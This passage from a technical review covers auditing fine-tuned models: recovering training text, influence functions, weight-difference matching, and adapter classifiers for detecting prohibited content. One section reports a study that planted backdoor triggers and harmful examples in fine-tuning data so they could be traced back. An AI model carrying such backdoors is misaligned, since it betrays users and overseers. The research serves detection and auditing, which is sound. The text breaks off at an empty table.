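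The researchers also tested ten adapters trained on existing datasets of reasoning problems. The four adapters that were each trained on one dataset without written-out reasoning all scored 5, but here the grade was for identifying the subject, task and format. For some adapters, the method also recovered exact question templates and made-up names from the training data.

### When a match is proof

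Some recovered details identify the training collection better than others, as two invented scientists from the synthetic documents show. Dr. Marina Castelletti appears in 98.9% of the training documents about Roman concrete and in none of the other four collections, so her name in a model's output would point to that collection. Dr. Elena Rodriguez appears in all five, apparently because the AI model that wrote the documents kept reusing the name. Recovering her name suggests that the trainer used text from that AI model, but it doesn't identify the collection.

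The frequency of a detail in recovered text can also be misleading. Rodriguez appears in only 0.5% of the cake-baking documents, but in 49% of the text recovered from the adapters trained on them. Brzozowski and colleagues could not establish why. An auditor who saw only the recovered text would wrongly conclude that about half of the training documents mentioned her.

Zhang and colleagues give three signs that a match is unlikely to be chance: the passage is long (perhaps 50 tokens, or two to three sentences), its wording is hard to predict, and the prompt is short or unrelated to the passage. Output that continues "1 2 3 4" with "5 6 7 8", or repeats a string from the prompt, is not evidence of what the model was trained on.

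An auditor with the base model can roughly estimate how likely a model is to produce a passage without being fine-tuned on it. If a 50-token passage has an average loss of 2.5 per token under the base model, the chance that the base model produces it in one attempt is e⁻¹²⁵, or about 10⁻⁵⁴. Fine-tuning on similar records might lower the average loss to 1.0 and raise the chance to about 10⁻²², which is still negligible after millions of attempts. A five-token stock phrase with an average loss of 0.3 has a 22% chance even under the base model.

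The calculation assumes that the auditor knew the passage before looking at the output. A model trained on medical notes can write a convincing note about a patient who does not exist, and an auditor who then searches a large database for someone with the same age and symptoms may find one by chance. A hospital should therefore look for a long match with the exact wording of its own record, and check that the passage is much more likely under the fine-tune than under the base model. Even an exact match shows only that the trainer used the text, possibly from a copy published elsewhere.

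A hub that screens for abuse images cannot legally recover training images, because doing so could mean generating abuse images. Wu and colleagues report that they could recover some information about training captions without generating a picture, by comparing the first layers that fine-tuning had changed. This might give a hub a clue to the subject of the images, but a caption may contain little more than a trigger word.

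## Tracing a fine-tune back to candidate documents

A passage recovered from a model identifies its source only if it closely matches the source text. A fine-tune may have learned to give dangerous medical advice from certain forum posts without ever repeating a sentence from them. Training data attribution tries to trace behaviour like this to particular documents by calculating how training on each one would change the model's weights. The method ranks only the candidate documents that the auditor supplies.

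### The influence function

Suppose the trainer had left out one document and trained again. How much worse would the new model predict a certain output? Retraining once per document would answer this but is far too expensive, so influence functions estimate the answer from the finished model. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give a full derivation, which runs roughly as follows:

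1. Training on n documents ends at weights θ*, where the average loss is as low as possible. The gradient of the average loss, meaning its slope with respect to each weight, is zero there.
2. Give one document z a little extra weight ε in the average, which shifts the lowest point. Setting ε = −1/n deletes the document.
3. The extra weight pushes the model along −ε∇L(z), where ∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. As the weights move, the other documents push back, more strongly where the average loss curves steeply. The Hessian H, a matrix of second derivatives, describes this curvature. The forces balance once the weights have moved by −εH⁻¹∇L(z).
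4. Multiplying this movement by the gradient of the loss on the output in question, z′, gives the change in that loss.

For a deleted document, the loss on z′ therefore rises by about 1/n times

I(z, z′) = ∇L(z′)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

The first factor, the query gradient, shows which weight changes would affect the output. The last factor, the training gradient, shows which changes the document would cause. The inverse Hessian between them scales those changes, making them larger in directions where the loss is flat and smaller where it curves sharply. A high positive score means the document supported the output.

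For example, suppose someone trains a model with a single weight θ on 100 numbers, and its loss on a number x is ½(θ − x)². Training sets θ to the average of the numbers, say 5, where the gradient for x is 5 − x and the Hessian is 1. If one training number is 9 and the query is 8, the score is (−3) × (−4) = 12, so deleting the 9 should raise the loss on 8 by about 12/100 = 0.12. Retraining without the 9 raises it by 0.122.

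### Influence and membership

The trainer never used the number 10, but its score is (−3) × (−5) = 15, higher than the score of the 9 that was in the training set. The formula can score any document because it uses only the document's gradient. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), which traces losses of safety back to training data, describes each document by the gradient it would induce in a reference model. This gradient can be computed whether or not the document was used in training.

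The method can also miss data the trainer used. A 5 in the training set, for example, has a gradient of zero, so it scores zero for every query. Researchers often rescale gradients to the same length so that large ones don't dominate, but unused documents still get scores.

An influence score estimates how much a document affects the model, assuming the document was in the training data. Membership inference tests that assumption. An auditor could run such a test by comparing a candidate's influence score with the scores of a held-out set of similar documents.

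Influence estimates can be poor even for known training documents. Neural networks rarely reach a true minimum, their Hessians may have no usable inverse, and retraining with a different random seed gives different results. Considering documents one at a time can also miss the effect of a group. If a training set contains two copies of a medical note, deleting one may change little, but deleting both removes what the model learned from it. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the real effects of removing or reweighting examples.

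### Approximating the Hessian

The Hessian has a row and a column for every weight. A rank-16 adapter on one 4096 × 4096 layer has 131,072 weights, so its Hessian has 17 billion entries. The full layer's Hessian has about 281 trillion. Sindlinger and colleagues compare three ways to avoid computing the Hessian.

Gradient similarity, or GradSim, ignores curvature by replacing H with the identity matrix. The score is then the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

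TrackStar estimates curvature from the gradients. It multiplies each gradient by its transpose, averages the results over the training documents and the queries, and uses the average to downweight directions that would otherwise dominate every score.

K-FAC is the most faithful of the three in theory. It treats each layer separately and uses the fact that a layer's gradient is the product of its input and an error signal at its output. If these two are statistically independent, the layer's curvature matrix factors into two much smaller ones. For a 4096 × 4096 layer, the two smaller matrices have about 34 million entries in total, compared with 281 trillion in the full matrix.

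TrackStar and K-FAC normally fit the curvature in a pass over the training data. A developer can do this, but an outside auditor would have to use the candidate documents instead, which may give a different curvature.

Storage and computing time are further obstacles. A random projection can shrink each gradient while roughly preserving the angles between gradients. LoRIF, a method that *Follow the Gradient* builds on, stores only 64 numbers per layer for each document and works on models with 70 billion parameters. But as *Influcoder* (2026) points out, the auditor still has to compute a gradient for every candidate. An ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds for 1,000 training examples in *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), and at that rate a million candidates would take about 13 days.

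### Versions for adapters

With LoRA, only the small matrices A and B need gradients. DataInf, LESS and LoGra all use this to reduce computation. LESS was designed to choose useful training data, and it compares gradients after adjusting them as the Adam optimizer does during training.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, tested these methods on adapters for three language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They mixed a small number of bad examples into ordinary instruction data. Some were openly harmful, and others planted a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model misbehave. The methods then had to trace a bad answer to the examples that caused it. The table shows the share of bad examples among the ten highest-ranked, from the worst to the best of the three models:

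| Method | Harmful examples | Backdoor examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Classic influence function | 0.1–3.5% | 0.7–5.3% |
| DataInf | 0–3.7% | 0.7–3.0% |
| LoGra | 17.9–36.3% | 3.5–8.3% |
| LESS | 90.4–97.8% | 5.6–24.2% |
| RepT | 99.3–100% | 100% |

RepT, the researchers' own method, describes each example by the model's internal state at the end of the prompt and the gradient of the internal state at the first word of the answer. LESS did nearly as well as RepT on harmful examples but poorly on backdoors, so an auditor can't assume that a method validated on one kind of data will work on another.

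All the candidates in this test came from the real training file, so the results don't give a false-positive rate for documents outside it. They are still encouraging for a hub that has obtained an uploader's dataset and wants to find the bad examples in it.

A single bad answer may also be a poor query for a hub looking for a kind of content, because the highest-ranked documents often just share wording with the query, as Kowal and colleagues note. They replace the query with a direction in the model's internal activations that represents a trait such as "evil". To test this, they fine-tuned adapters on datasets in which half the examples were misaligned, removed the highest-ranked examples and trained again. On all four datasets, their method reduced the trait more than ordinary influence functions did.

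A much simpler score, which compares a document's activations directly with the trait direction, took 57 seconds per 1,000 examples and did about as well as ordinary influence functions in many settings. This score shows especially clearly that influence is different from membership in the training data, because an "evil" document will score highly whether or not anyone trained on it.

### A controlled test of influence scores

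Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the documents ranked as most influential contain what the model learned. They trained one model on a full collection and another on the same collection without the sentences that had a chosen property, such as a grammatical construction. They kept only the questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, since the removed sentences plausibly explain those answers. Then they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences had the property.

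They trained the models from scratch, on up to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question paired a correct sentence with an incorrect one, for example "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". The researchers ranked training sentences by how much more they supported the correct version. For the largest model, the share of the top ten with the property was:

| Property | Questions | GradSim | TrackStar | K-FAC |
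|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reflexives ("hurt himself") | 354 | 11.9% | 20.1% | 30.3% |
| Negative polarity ("not playing anymore") | 33 | 34.5% | 45.2% | 50.9% |
| Quantifiers after "there" ("There are few cars") | 69 | 76.7% | 77.8% | 85.5% |
| Word order in questions ("Which girls ran?") | 191 | 37.1% | 15.4% | 50.4% |

Sentences without the property were often still relevant. For instance, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy".

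Facts were harder to trace. The researchers looked for sentences that mention both parts of a fact, such as Paris and France. Such sentences made up at most 35% of the best method's top ten for the model in the table and 26% for another model trained on Wikipedia. With K-FAC on the Wikipedia model, 66% of the top-ranked sentences mentioned only one part of the fact. Very short fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", also ranked highly, which the researchers attribute to rescaling the gradients. If an auditor asked why a model links a named patient to a disease, the top documents might therefore mention only the patient or only the disease.

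Sindlinger and colleagues also tried BM25, a standard keyword search that ranks sentences by the words they share with the query. For reflexives, all of its top ten sentences had the property. It matched the best influence method on word order in questions and did worse on the rest, including facts. But BM25 doesn't use the model, so it would return the same sentences even if the model had never been trained on them. A list of documents can therefore be perfectly relevant without being evidence that the model was trained on them.

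The influence methods do use the model, but for reflexives and word order in questions, they found sentences with the property only slightly more often when the model had learned from those sentences than when it had not. The methods also had the advantage of pairs of correct and incorrect sentences, which an auditor will seldom have. Without the incorrect sentences, precision fell substantially for reflexives and negative polarity.

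These were small models, trained once each, and the researchers did not test fine-tunes. They cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact ranked in the top 500 in only 30–55% of cases. They warn that influence functions may misidentify the responsible data and lead to "unwarranted blame".

### Disagreement between methods

*On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 LoRA fine-tunes, made from seven base models and five datasets. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, similarity in meaning as measured by a separate model, or shared words. For each fine-tune, they scored 1,000 random training documents.

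Methods that used different kinds of information mostly disagreed. The researchers tried to use one method's scores to predict which of two documents another method would rank higher, where guessing would be right half the time. When the two methods used different kinds of information, accuracy exceeded 65% only if one measured shared words and the other measured similarity in meaning. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. Even plain gradient similarity and influence functions, which both use gradients, produced full rankings with a negligible correlation.

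Manual inspection suggested that keyword search often matched documents because they shared a prompt template, while methods based on gradients and internal states tended to group examples with similar behaviour. Some of these groups contained both safety refusals and statements about the model's knowledge cut-off, although the topics were unrelated.

Schoenegger and Roth warn that someone acting in bad faith could choose whichever method supports their claim, even after other methods had given negative results. Suppose a publisher turned four unrelated attribution methods into tests, each with a false-positive rate of 5%. If it ran all four and reported only the most incriminating result, the overall false-positive rate would be about 19%. A court or hub should therefore require the accuser to name the method before running it, or to disclose every method tried.

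### Matching the weight difference

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents SELECT, a method that starts from the weight difference between the base model and the fine-tune, whereas influence functions require a model output to analyse. SELECT searches a large public text collection for documents that, if trained on together, would move the base model's weights towards those of the fine-tune. It searches existing text because text consists of discrete tokens, so an auditor can't reconstruct it through gradual adjustments, as researchers do with training images.

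The method has four steps:

1. Label the candidates. If the fine-tune sorts news by topic, the auditor lets it assign a topic to every text in the collection. Most of the texts won't be news, but the later steps should discard the unhelpful ones.
2. Create intermediate checkpoints. A document's gradient changes during training, and the auditor has only the first and last models. SELECT therefore blends their weights, θ̂ = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ_f, for several values of t between 0 and 1. Here θ₀ is the base model and θ_f the fine-tune.
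3. Compute and compress the gradients. To save computation, SELECT uses only the last layer's gradient and randomly projects it to 4,096 numbers.
4. Choose documents one at a time, so that their combined effect points from the base model towards the fine-tune.

The sign matters in the last step. Training moves weights against the gradient, so a document that helps has a high value of

−∇ℓ(x; θ₀) · (θ_f − θ₀)

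The formula in Morris and colleagues' paper omits the minus sign, so as written it would favour documents that push the model away from the fine-tune.

Suppose the model has two weights and fine-tuning moved it in the direction (1, 1). Two nearly identical sports stories, A and A′, have the gradient (−3, −1), so training on either moves the weights along (3, 1). A business story, B, moves them along (0, 2). The auditor picks A first and then needs a second document:

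| Second document | Combined update with A | Dot product with (1, 1) | Cosine with (1, 1) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A′ | (6, 2) | 8 | 0.89 |
| B | (3, 3) | 6 | 1.00 |

The dot product favours the second sports story, while the cosine favours the business story, which corrects the direction. Morris and colleagues print their objective as a sum of dot products, so the best set is the documents with the highest individual scores, however repetitive they are. Their algorithm adds the chosen gradient to every remaining candidate before it chooses again, but this raises all the dot products by the same amount and leaves their order unchanged. The update can prevent redundant choices only if the algorithm compares angles, as in the last column, which the researchers presumably intended.

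### Useful substitutes

To test SELECT, Morris and colleagues trained new models on the 1,000 documents it chose. For the classification tasks, SELECT chose from 10,000 Wikipedia passages. The models trained on the true data used 10,000 examples. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.

| Training data | News topics (AG News), accuracy | Encyclopaedia categories (DBPedia), accuracy | Film reviews (IMDB), accuracy | Web text, perplexity |
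|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random selection | 65.6% | 40.2% | 55.2% | 3.31 |
| Highest individual scores | 48.0% | 20.5% | 53.2% | 9.93 |
| SELECT | 80.1% | 59.9% | 63.8% | 2.30 |
| True data | 88.3% | 88.0% | 80.9% | 2.01 |

The web-text results are for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters. On the 1-billion-parameter version, SELECT reached 2.61 and choosing the texts with the lowest perplexity reached 2.63, so the gradients added almost nothing there.

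Morris and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which optimizer the trainer used, but a wrong guess is probably not a serious problem. When they varied the optimizer for the original and new models, perplexity with SELECT ranged from 1.97 to 2.73, always better than with random selection.

SELECT finds useful data, but it does not identify the data that the trainer used. In the news test, it selected 1,000 Wikipedia passages, none of which the trainer had used. *Evaluating Sample Utility for Data Selection by Mimicking Model Weights*, from Apple, uses a similar alignment between gradients and weights to judge how useful a sample would be for training a new model. That usefulness is closer to what SELECT measures than whether the trainer used a document.

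The similarity scores support this reading. Morris and colleagues measured the distance in meaning between the selected collection and the true one. On AG News, the distance was 1.11 for random selection and 1.07 for SELECT. In a separate check, replacing all the selected documents with true ones lowered it to 0.685. If the scales are comparable, SELECT closed only about a tenth of the gap between random documents and the real ones. On web text, the distance barely changed, from 1.331 to 1.329. Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores also gave 1.329, despite a perplexity of 9.93.

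Accuracy does not reliably identify the source either. The new model reached 81.8% accuracy when SELECT chose from AG News articles and 79.2% when SELECT chose from Wikipedia passages. For the encyclopaedia task, the figures were 60.3% and 59.4%. Thudi and colleagues showed that different data can produce nearly the same change in a model in an individual training step. SELECT also doesn't estimate how much of the training data came from each source. Researchers use other methods to predict those proportions from weights.

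In one experiment that came closer to identification, the researchers mixed the true fine-tuning data into the public collection and raised its share from 10% to about 90%. Accuracy and similarity to the true data both improved, and they conclude that someone may be able to locate leaked training data this way. But in a collection that is 90% true data, random selection would also return about 90% true documents, and they do not report how many of the selected documents were true at each level. To measure a false-positive rate, they would also have to run SELECT on fine-tunes whose trainers had not used the leaked documents and count how many of those documents it selected.

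## Classifiers trained on adapters whose data is known

Researchers can fit a classifier to adapters they trained themselves, so that it learns how training on a certain kind of content changes a model. This method suits a hub that screens for prohibited content, because it requires neither the uploader's dataset nor a list of candidate records.

Most of the experiments follow the same design:

1. Choose some categories of content, such as birds and faces, and train many adapters on each. Vary the rank, learning rate and other settings at random so that they don't give the category away.
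2. Convert every adapter into a list of numbers of the same length, called its features.
3. Fit a classifier, often a simple linear one, that predicts the category from the features.
4. Test it on adapters left out of step 3.

How well a classifier's test score predicts its performance on new adapters depends on which adapters are held out for testing. Suppose every bird adapter was trained on one photo collection and every face adapter on another. If the researchers hold out a random fifth of the adapters, the classifier can do well just by recognizing the two collections, perhaps from their sharpness or framing, and may then fail on adapters trained on other people's bird photographs. Researchers can prevent this with a leave-one-dataset-out test, in which they withhold every adapter trained on one dataset, fit the classifier to the rest, and check whether it puts the withheld adapters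 in the right category. This test is closer to a hub's situation, because an uploader's private collection is usually new to the hub.

### Converting weights to features

An adapter file stores the matrices B and A, but these make poor features. For any invertible r × r matrix G, the pair BG and G⁻¹A has the same product as B and A, so two files can contain completely different numbers and change the model in exactly the same way. *Learning on LoRAs* (2024) was an early proposal for classifiers that treat all such pairs alike. Han, Neri and colleagues (2026), in *W2T*, instead convert each pair to a standard form using the singular value decomposition:

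ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each term responds to one direction v in the layer's input and adds a vector along one direction u to the layer's output. All the u and v vectors have length 1, and the numbers σ, in descending order, give each term's strength. The decomposition depends only on ΔW, apart from signs and ties.

Han and colleagues trained adapters on subsets of three collections and predicted each subset's attributes from the weights. With image adapters, the AUC was 0.90 for facial features and 0.74 for bird traits, but it was 0.61 for the emotions expressed in a language model's training texts. An ordinary neural network that used the raw matrices B and A scored between 0.48 and 0.52 on all three, no better than guessing. The test adapters came from the same collections as the training adapters, so these scores don't show how well the method would work on a new dataset.

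### The strongest direction of change

Africa and colleagues, at the UK AI Security Institute, keep only u₁ from each layer. They start from a simplified model of an adapter that has learned a single subject:

ΔW = γwaᵀ

Here a is a cue in the layer's input, w is what the adapter adds to the output when the cue is present, and γ is the strength of the change.

Take w = (3, 4) and a = (1, 0). The matrix γwaᵀ then has the rows (3γ, 0) and (4γ, 0), and it turns an input (x₁, x₂) into γx₁(3, 4). The output always lies along (3, 4), whatever the input. Since w has length √(3² + 4²) = 5,

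γwaᵀ = 5γ · u₁v₁ᵀ, with u₁ = (0.6, 0.8) and v₁ = (1, 0)

This is already the singular value decomposition, so u₁ is (0.6, 0.8) for any positive γ. Tripling γ only triples the strength, and changing the cue to (0, 1) changes only v₁. In this simplified model, neither a stronger adapter nor a new trigger word would affect u₁.

Real adapters contain other changes too. If the main term has strength s and the rest of the matrix has largest singular value ε < s, the sine of the angle between u₁ and w is at most ε/(s − ε). With s = 5 and ε = 1, the bound is 0.25, so u₁ is at most about 14 degrees from w.

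LoRA's initialization also favours u₁ over v₁. B starts at zero and A starts random, so the first step moves B along w, while the cue a affects the product only through the random A. On the main benchmark, u₁ gave an AUC of 0.979 and v₁ gave 0.822.

That benchmark has 957 adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Africa and colleagues trained 300 on synthetic faces grouped by apparent age, 300 on single genera of wildlife, and 357 on birds, scenes, objects, textures and satellite images of land. For each adapter, they took u₁ from the 16 layers through which the caption influences the image and joined them into a list of 12,480 numbers. They then fitted a logistic regression to these lists.

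The AUC for telling one subject from the other six averaged 0.976, and it fell to 0.50 when the researchers shuffled the labels. They could not recover the rank, learning rate or optimizer from u₁, so the classifier was not relying on the training settings. But when the classifier had to choose among all seven subjects, its accuracy averaged across subjects was only 76%. Most of its errors involved natural images, such as birds, scenes and textures.

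Apparent age is the subject most relevant to a hub's concerns. A classifier using only the face adapters distinguished adults, youths and children with an average AUC of 0.993. All the faces came from one dataset, so differences between datasets can't explain this result.

The researchers tested for false positives by running the age detector on 627 adapters trained on unrelated content. The detector divides its probability among three age groups, so complete uncertainty would give each a third. The highest of the three probabilities averaged 36.7%, and no adapter exceeded the 70% threshold for a confident error. Zero errors in 627 adapters are compatible with an error rate of up to 0.5%, at 95% confidence, so a hub with 63,000 similar adapters could still get about 300 false flags.

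The detector also gave low-confidence predictions for 100 adapters trained on images of people, with an average top probability of 40% and no confident errors. Africa and colleagues conclude that it responds to age and not to faces in general. However, the people in those images presumably had visible ages, and a good age detector should recognize at least the obvious adults. A detector that works only on faces from its own training dataset would produce the same result.

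The researchers then trained 270 adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces, with between 10% and 90% child images. The detector had been trained only on unmixed adapters, but the probability it assigned to "child" rose steadily with the share of child images (a rank correlation of 0.94) and passed 0.5 at about 55% child images. An auditor could use the score to rank adapters for review, but one trained on 10% child images would probably look like an adult adapter.

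Africa and colleagues used harmless stand-ins for every adapter in these experiments, training none of them on abuse images or sexual images of any kind. A hub would need to detect sexual content as well as age, because even a perfect age detector would flag an adapter trained on school portraits. The researchers acknowledge that their results do not guarantee detection of adapters that combine the two.

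### Probing with noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and the child-safety organization Thorn, examine how an adapter changes the model's internal computation. After an image generator such as Stable Diffusion has removed the noise step by step, a separate decoder turns the result into a picture. Their method, Gaussian probing, omits the decoder:

1. Draw random noise ν.
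2. Run the denoising network with the adapter for T steps, without a text prompt.
3. Record the activations H, the values inside one or more chosen layers, at every step.
4. Repeat with new noise, m times in all, and average:

Φ = (1/mT) · Σⱼ Σₜ H⁽ᵗ⁾(νⱼ)

The average Φ is the adapter's list of features. Suriyakumar and colleagues used 1,024 noise samples and 30 steps in their controlled study. They argue that a small weight change Δ shifts the activations by roughly JΔ, where the matrix J measures how sensitive the activations are to each weight. So weight changes that barely affect the computation also barely affect the features, but they can greatly change the input to a classifier that uses raw weights.

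Before trying the method on real CSAM adapters, the researchers trained 1,000 adapters on ordinary images and 1,000 on adult pornography, with ranks from 4 to 256 and training sets of one to 1,000 images. For comparison, they fitted a second classifier to the raw weights, compressed by random projection. Both classifiers were almost perfect on random test adapters for all three image generators. The researchers treat this result as an upper limit on performance with real uploads, which vary in ways they had controlled.

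The leave-one-dataset-out test withheld one ordinary and one pornographic dataset at a time. Both methods still did well. Raw weights did better than probing on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev but worse on SDXL. The study used thousands of adapters but only three pornographic datasets, so it has only three examples of an unfamiliar pornographic dataset.

Probing only the image network missed adapters that change only the text encoder, the part of the model that processes the caption. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, also probing activations from the text encoder raised the true-positive rate by 28 percentage points. Africa and colleagues did not test u₁ on text encoders, although 49.5% of the uploaded adapters with detailed training records changed the text encoder.

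Africa and colleagues also compared u₁ with Gaussian probing on their own adapters:

| Task | u₁, AUC | Gaussian probing, AUC |
|---|---:|---:|
| Apparent age | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Wildlife genus | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Seven subjects | 0.976 | 0.986 |

They probed a single layer, but Suriyakumar and colleagues found that combining several layers works better, so the comparison may understate how well probing can work. Probing and u₁ make different mistakes. Combining the two methods raised the AUC for each of the seven subjects to at least 0.993, and accuracy averaged across subjects rose to about 90%, compared with 74% for u₁ and 82% for probing on the same adapters. Using u₁ takes much less compute than probing because it doesn't require running the model.

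### Dataset identity or content

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested whether the classifiers detected pornography or just the datasets it came from. For each pair of datasets, they trained a classifier to tell which one an adapter had been trained on. If the features reflect only whether the content is pornographic, the classifier should succeed when one dataset is pornographic and the other is ordinary, and fail when both are the same kind.

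Gaussian probing showed this pattern on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and FLUX.1-dev. Raw weights could also distinguish two ordinary datasets or two pornographic ones, so they often revealed which dataset the trainer had used. Results on SDXL were mixed, because probing seemed to pick up some dataset identity there too.

The researchers conclude that classifiers trained on raw weights did better on withheld datasets because they exploit dataset identity. This is not entirely convincing, because a classifier can't recognize a dataset it has never encountered, though it could still benefit from incidental traits, such as image quality, that the dataset shares with others of its kind. But raw weights may also contain real information about content that probing misses. For example, the ordinary datasets included both photographs and paintings, which a method sensitive to content should be able to tell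 apart.

Africa and colleagues tested for the same problem using birds from two sources, a collection of many bird species and the woodpecker genus *Melanerpes* in a wildlife collection. They trained a detector on birds from one source and tested it on birds from the other. The non-bird adapters included butterflies from the wildlife collection, so the detector couldn't succeed just by recognizing that collection.

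The last column below is an estimate that assumes both groups' scores follow normal curves with the same spread.

| Training birds | Test birds | AUC | Estimated detection at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Both sources | Both sources | 0.957 | 54% |
| Woodpeckers | Many species | 0.85 | 19% |
| Many species | Woodpeckers | 0.77 | 10% |

The detector learned something about birds in general, since both cross-source AUCs are well above 0.5. But a hub that relied on the AUC of 0.957 would greatly overestimate how many adapters from an unfamiliar source it could catch. Part of the drop may be because woodpeckers are an unusually narrow sample of birds. The researchers did not repeat the test for age with a second face dataset, so the 0.993 could fall in the same way.

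### Domains of text adapters

Rane (2026), in *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes*, ran a leave-one-dataset-out test on language models. Rane trained 36 adapters for Qwen3.5-0.8B, two for each of 18 public datasets, using different random seeds. The datasets covered medicine, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Rane fixed the prompts, test procedure and scoring code before training the adapters to avoid tuning the analysis to the results.

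The study compared three sets of features. The weight features describe the size and singular values of each layer's changes, but not their directions. The activation features summarize the model's internal state as it processes 200 neutral prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." The output features summarize the length, vocabulary and meaning of its answers.

| Features | Correct domain, unseen dataset | 95% interval | Correct dataset, known dataset |
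|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weights | 42% (15 of 36) | 19–64% | 100% |
| Activations | 61% (22 of 36) | 42–81% | 100% |
| Outputs | 64% (23 of 36) | 42–86% | 94% |
| Guessing | 20% | | 5.6% |

The intervals are wide because there are only 18 datasets, and two adapters trained on the same dataset are not independent evidence. The interval for weights includes 20%, so that result could be due to chance. The results for activations and outputs differ by only one adapter, which is too little to say which is better.

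The errors would matter to an auditor looking for medical data. The classifier that used activations labelled three of the eight creative-writing adapters as medical, so its false-positive rate among the 28 non-medical adapters was at least 11%. In a separate test, the weight classifier labelled all five rank-64 adapters as medical, although only one was. Rane had trained all 36 adapters at rank 16, and varying the rank, as the image studies did, might have reduced this problem.

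The near-perfect results in the last column show only that a classifier can recognize an adapter's dataset after learning from a different adapter trained on the same data. A pilot study mistakenly tested domain classification this way and got 100% accuracy. Rane discovered the mistake by shuffling the labels. This check works because a classifier that recognizes individual datasets can learn any label for them, even a wrong one.

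Recognizing a known dataset could still be useful. A newspaper publisher could train adapters on its own archive and check whether a suspect adapter resembles them. The match would not have to depend on the exact records, since Rane's classifiers identified the dataset 98% to 100% of the time when a third adapter per dataset was trained on newly drawn text. But Rane's classifier always chooses one of the 18 datasets, even for an adapter trained on something else. The publisher would first need to measure how often its own classifier wrongly names the archive when an adapter was trained on another newspaper's text.

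*Delta Activations* (Xu, Sethi and colleagues, 2025) reports a seemingly stronger result for domains, but the fine-tunes may have clustered by dataset instead, because each domain had only one dataset, which the researchers had split into three parts. They gave each fine-tune five generic prompts and measured how far its final activations had moved from the base model's. The fine-tunes formed clear clusters by domain, with a score of 0.61 on a scale from −1 to 1, compared with −0.04 for raw adapter weights.

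### Estimating proportions

Training sets often mix several kinds of data. Xu and colleagues found that the activation shifts roughly add up when a trainer combines datasets. For a model trained on both mathematics and common-sense questions, the shift had a similarity of 0.65 to the sum of the shifts from training on each dataset alone, compared with 0.58 and 0.48 to the individual shifts. An auditor might therefore be able to estimate how much of each kind of data the trainer used.

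*WARP*, from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, does this by combining the weight difference with sample texts from each candidate category. It blends the base model and the fine-tune at 15 points, much as SELECT does, and measures how strongly training on each sample would push the blended model θ̃ towards the fine-tune θ_f:

score = −∇ℓ(x; θ̃) · (θ_f − θ̃) / ‖θ_f − θ̃‖

The method rescales the scores at each point and averages them by category. A small neural network trained on other fine-tunes with known data mixtures then uses these averages to estimate each category's share of the training data.

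*WARP* reports tests on full fine-tunes of BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, with 40 known mixtures for each dataset. The categories were labels within a dataset, such as news topics or star ratings. The table gives average error in percentage points for *WARP* and two simpler methods. One assumes equal shares, and the other counts how many sample texts from each category a membership test flags.

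| Dataset (categories) | Equal shares | BERT, membership | BERT, *WARP* | GPT-2, membership | GPT-2, *WARP* |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SNLI, sentence pairs (3) | 22.0 | 7.4 | 8.7 | 21.4 | 10.6 |
| AG News, topics (4) | 17.9 | 8.4 | 3.4 | 20.0 | 11.5 |
| Yelp, star ratings (5) | 14.9 | 6.4 | 2.3 | 9.1 | 12.9 |
| Yahoo, topics (10) | 6.9 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 5.9 | 6.4 |
| Average | 15.4 | 6.3 | 4.6 | 14.1 | 10.4 |

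*WARP* had a lower average error than the membership method on both models, but did worse in four of the eight comparisons. With ten categories on GPT-2, *WARP* was barely better than assuming equal shares.

An auditor can't use *WARP* to show that a small amount of prohibited data was present. With a typical error of ten percentage points, an estimated share of 5% could mean there was none, and the formula for the shares never gives exactly zero. The auditor must also know the possible categories and have samples from each, so most hubs couldn't use it to screen for CSAM.

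Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, estimate the proportions of a training mixture without sample texts or a base model. They represent a language model as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as connections, and train another network to predict the mixture from the graph. They design the graph so that the prediction stays the same when the neurons are renumbered, since renumbering doesn't affect what the model computes.

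The test used models trained from scratch on Shakespeare, children's stories and Wikipedia in varying proportions. The average error was about 12 percentage points, compared with 14 for an earlier graph method and 20 for a network that took the weights as a plain list. The models had only 90,000 to 150,000 parameters, about as many as a rank-16 adapter for one large layer, so the results may not carry over to fine-tunes of normal size.

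The same approach can also detect whether someone has fine-tuned a model. On 4,000 somewhat larger models, half of them fine-tuned with LoRA, the best version was right 86% of the time. This might help an auditor who doesn't know a model's history, although all the models were first trained on Shakespeare and all the fine-tuning used Wikipedia.

Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, estimate what share of the training records have a particular property, such as a female patient in a medical conversation. Their simpler method generates thousands of conversations with the fine-tune and counts how many involve a woman. Their other method trains comparison models on data with known shares of women, from 20% to 80%, and learns how the frequency of words such as "her" and "ovaries" varies with that share.

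The results depended heavily on which part of each conversation the trainer used. The table gives the average error for Llama-1 in percentage points.

| Text used in fine-tuning | Method | 30% female | 50% female | 70% female |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
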